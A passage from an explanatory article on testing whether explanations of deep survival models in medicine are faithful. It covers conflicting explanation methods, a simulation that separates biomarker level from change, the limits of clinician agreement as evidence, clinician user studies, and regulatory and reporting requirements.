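A doctor might conclude from the CoxSig chart alone that the first marker results still matter years later, but from the Dynamic-DeepHit chart that they hardly do. Nguyen and Guilloux advise interpreting these explanations cautiously.

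The explanations disagree, but each may still describe its own model correctly. CoxSig's pattern could come from its design, since a model that relies on the total change since the start will give weight to both ends of the record. Both markers also tend to rise as breast cancer spreads, so a network could rely mainly on one of them.

When equally accurate models show different patterns, an analyst shouldn't present one model's pattern as a finding about the disease. Patterns that the models share are better supported, but here they share little more than the importance of tumour markers. Even that could partly reflect how doctors order the tests, because all three models learned from the same records.

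Different explanation methods can also disagree about a single model. In their master's thesis on lymphoma patients, *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Tomasson and Westerkull (2026) applied several methods to their survival models and described the resulting patterns as "complementary but inconsistent". Running a second method on the same network takes little extra work, and if the two disagree, the analyst can use the random comparison to check whether one of them is faulty.

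### Patients in whom only the level or only the change matters

None of these checks shows whether an explanation distinguishes a high value from a rising one. To test this, the analyst needs simulated patients whose risk depends on only one of the two. In DynSHAP's simulation the hazard depended on a biomarker's level, and in DynSurvX's the risk process responded to changes, but neither compared two datasets that differed only in whether risk depended on level or change. The following simulation does, and it can run on a laptop.

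Every patient has a biomarker test on each of days 0 to 4, in standardised units. Draw the latest level $L$ and the change $C$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tests are

$$x_4=L,\qquad x_0=L-C,\qquad x_t=x_0+\tfrac{t}{4}\,C+0.5\,\varepsilon_t\quad\text{for }t=1,2,3,$$

where each $\varepsilon_t$ is a new standard normal draw. The middle tests therefore add no information about risk once the first and last are known. Create a second biomarker in the same way, with no effect on survival. Then make two datasets that differ only in the daily hazard after day 4:

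$$h=0.02\,e^{L}\ \text{(only the level matters)},\qquad h=0.02\,e^{C}\ \text{(only the change matters)}.$$

Drawing $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\ln(U)/h$ gives a survival time in days. Everyone still alive after 30 days is censored. About 48% of patients die in either dataset, and even a perfect model would have a C-index of only about 0.73. The split is 5,000 patients for training, 1,000 for deciding when to stop training, and 1,000 for testing.

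Before looking at any explanation, check that the network has learned the right rule. Four constructed patients, with the middle tests on a straight line, are enough to see this. Their true 30-day risks are:

| First → last test | Only the level matters | Only the change matters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 → 1 | 80% | 45% |
| 2 → 1 | 80% | 20% |
| −2 → −1 | 20% | 80% |

If the network's predictions are far from these, the network or its training is at fault, and the test can't show whether the explanation is right. CoxSig, for example, uses only changes in a variable, so it can't do better than chance when only the variable's level matters.

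Now explain both networks. If they have learned the rules perfectly, the contributions to the log-hazard, compared with a patient whose values are all average, are as follows:

| Explanation | Only the level matters | Only the change matters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole series, patient 0 → 1 | +1 | +1 |
| First and last test, patient 0 → 1 | 0 and +1 | 0 and +1 |
| First and last test, patient 1 → 1 | 0 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
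| Movement along the path, patient 0 → 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Current level and change, patient 0 → 1 | +1 and 0 | 0 and +1 |

A ranking of whole series can't distinguish the two datasets, because the biomarker ranks first in both with the same average importance. Attributions to single tests can distinguish them for a patient who has been stable at 1, but not for one who started at an average value. To rely on these attributions, the analyst has to plot the first test's attribution against its value for many patients, as in the creatinine example. The line is flat if only the level matters and slopes downward if only the change matters.

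The fourth row shows the kind of contribution that the chain rule gives for TrajSurv. It also can't distinguish the two datasets by itself, because a bigger rise from the same start means a higher final level, so a rise of 1 adds 1 to the log-hazard in both. The reader also needs the effect of the starting value, which is +1 per unit if only the level matters and zero if only the change matters.

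In practice the networks won't be perfect and the charts will be messier, so it helps to have people read them blind. A colleague tosses a coin for each of 20 networks to choose which dataset it is trained on, then hands over the charts without labels. Someone guessing would name the right dataset for 15 or more networks only about 2% of the time, so an explanation fails if its readers get fewer than 15 right.

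If the explanation passes, the analyst can make the test harder by deleting half the measurements and filling the gaps with the same method used for the hospital's data. Another variation uses a hazard of $0.02\,e^{0.6L+0.8C}$, which keeps the death rate the same but makes the hazard depend on both level and change. The simulation doesn't include doctors' decisions, so the checks on missingness masks, treatment and discharge still require real records.

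### Why agreement with medical knowledge is weak evidence

Many papers use a quicker test, showing that the most important covariates are ones doctors already consider important. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, many participants liked charts of Shapley values because the charts matched their clinical experience. One clinician had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure, to rank first and said of the chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was.

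An explanation's agreement with doctors' expectations is weak evidence that it is faithful to the model, because an unfaithful explanation would often agree with them too. Doctors already consider all seven covariates in Nguyen and Guilloux's liver disease models relevant, so almost any ranking of them would look reasonable. If doctors find a faithful explanation sensible 90% of the time and an unfaithful one sensible 75% of the time, their approval raises the probability that an explanation is faithful only from 50% to about 55%.

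Agreement also can't show that a model is right for the wrong reason. Suppose a network relies on how often doctors ordered creatinine tests and ignores the results. If the chart combines both under "creatinine", a kidney specialist will approve of it, but the network may fail in a hospital that tests everyone daily. A doctor also can't use the chart to recognise a mistake if right and wrong predictions have the same leading covariates. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that these covariates may overlap and recommends comparing them between the two groups.

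Judging explanations by familiarity also counts against accurate explanations of models that behave unexpectedly. An explanation that the pneumonia model treats asthma as protective, for example, looks wrong to a doctor but describes the model correctly. Implausible explanations are therefore worth investigating, and plausible ones still have to pass the other tests.

### Studies with clinicians

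Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 clinicians, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics. AICare predicts the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients and the risk of preterm birth for women carrying more than one baby. Its screen shows the predicted risk at every visit, a list of covariates with importance scores from an attention mechanism, a comparison with other patients, and a summary written by a language model.

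Each clinician assessed ten real cases, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same record. Some clinicians used AICare first and others used it second. These were the main results:

| | With AICare | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0–100) | 41.6 | 47.5 | 0.023 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.71 | 3.29 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy, 8 clinicians | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.62 |
| Seconds per case, 12 clinicians | 118 | 113 | 0.77 |

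The accuracy figures correspond to 29 and 25 correct answers out of 40, so the study was far too small to show whether AICare helps. Clinicians became more confident, but there is no clear evidence that they were right more often. The model alone classified 80% of these cases correctly, so the clinicians would have been slightly more accurate if they had always followed its prediction.

The comparison condition in Zhu and colleagues' study had no AI, so any benefit could have come from the prediction or from a clearer display of the test results, and the importance scores may have contributed nothing. To isolate the effect of the scores, the study would have needed a condition with the prediction but no explanation.

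In the interviews, doctors' trust depended heavily on whether the explanations seemed plausible. One doctor said that the importance of sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking" and would prompt her to check the literature. A senior colleague distrusted the system because it ranked cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, higher than she thought it should. We can't tell from either reaction whether the network relied on those tests. But doctors did catch some errors by judging plausibility, such as a summary that listed digestive disease as a risk for a patient whose record showed none.

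A much larger experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. The researchers asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The explanations were based on the patients' chest X-rays. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that participants were right about 73% of the time without AI.

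Healthcare Dive reported that a standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey. Charts of laboratory values may be easier to read than markings on an X-ray, so the result might not apply to survival models. Still, developers can't assume that their explanations will protect patients from a biased model.

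The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also saw explanations. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, and the further gain from explanations was not statistically significant.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations helped, but the study included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Anything that makes clinicians follow advice more often will look helpful in such a study, even if it would also make them follow bad advice. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation creates unjustified trust.

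A good study therefore includes cases that the model gets wrong, and reports the clinicians' accuracy on them separately. It should also include fake explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the contributions among the covariates in ten cases and showed the results to clinicians without telling them about the shuffling. If clinicians decide equally well and feel equally confident with shuffled explanations, the real ones aren't giving them useful information.

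### What regulators ask for

In the United States, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final but non-binding guidance, explains which software is not regulated as a medical device. One condition, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The agency recommends describing the inputs, method, data and validation in plain language and providing patient-specific information such as missing values, but developers may choose another approach. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the review condition because clinicians lack the time to review it, so a model that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to trigger immediate care is still a device. In the European Union, AI-enabled medical devices still fall under the high-risk rules of the AI Act, according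 to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Medical Device Network summarises these rules as including clear user information and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act, as St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*.

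### What a report should disclose

*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* notes that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, requires transparent explanation and an evaluation of fairness. A report on a deep survival model should also state:

- the output, prediction time and horizon that the explanation refers to, with the model's C-index, calibration and number of events there;
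- how the developers filled missing values, whether the model received masks and time gaps, and how they treated discharge;
- the explanation method, its baseline or replacement values, and whether the chart shows signed or absolute contributions;
- how much each covariate's rank and sign varied between training runs, and what equally accurate models showed;
- the results of the comparison with random explanations and of the simulation of level and change, including any failures;
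- whether clinicians tested the explanation on wrong predictions, and how they did with shuffled charts.
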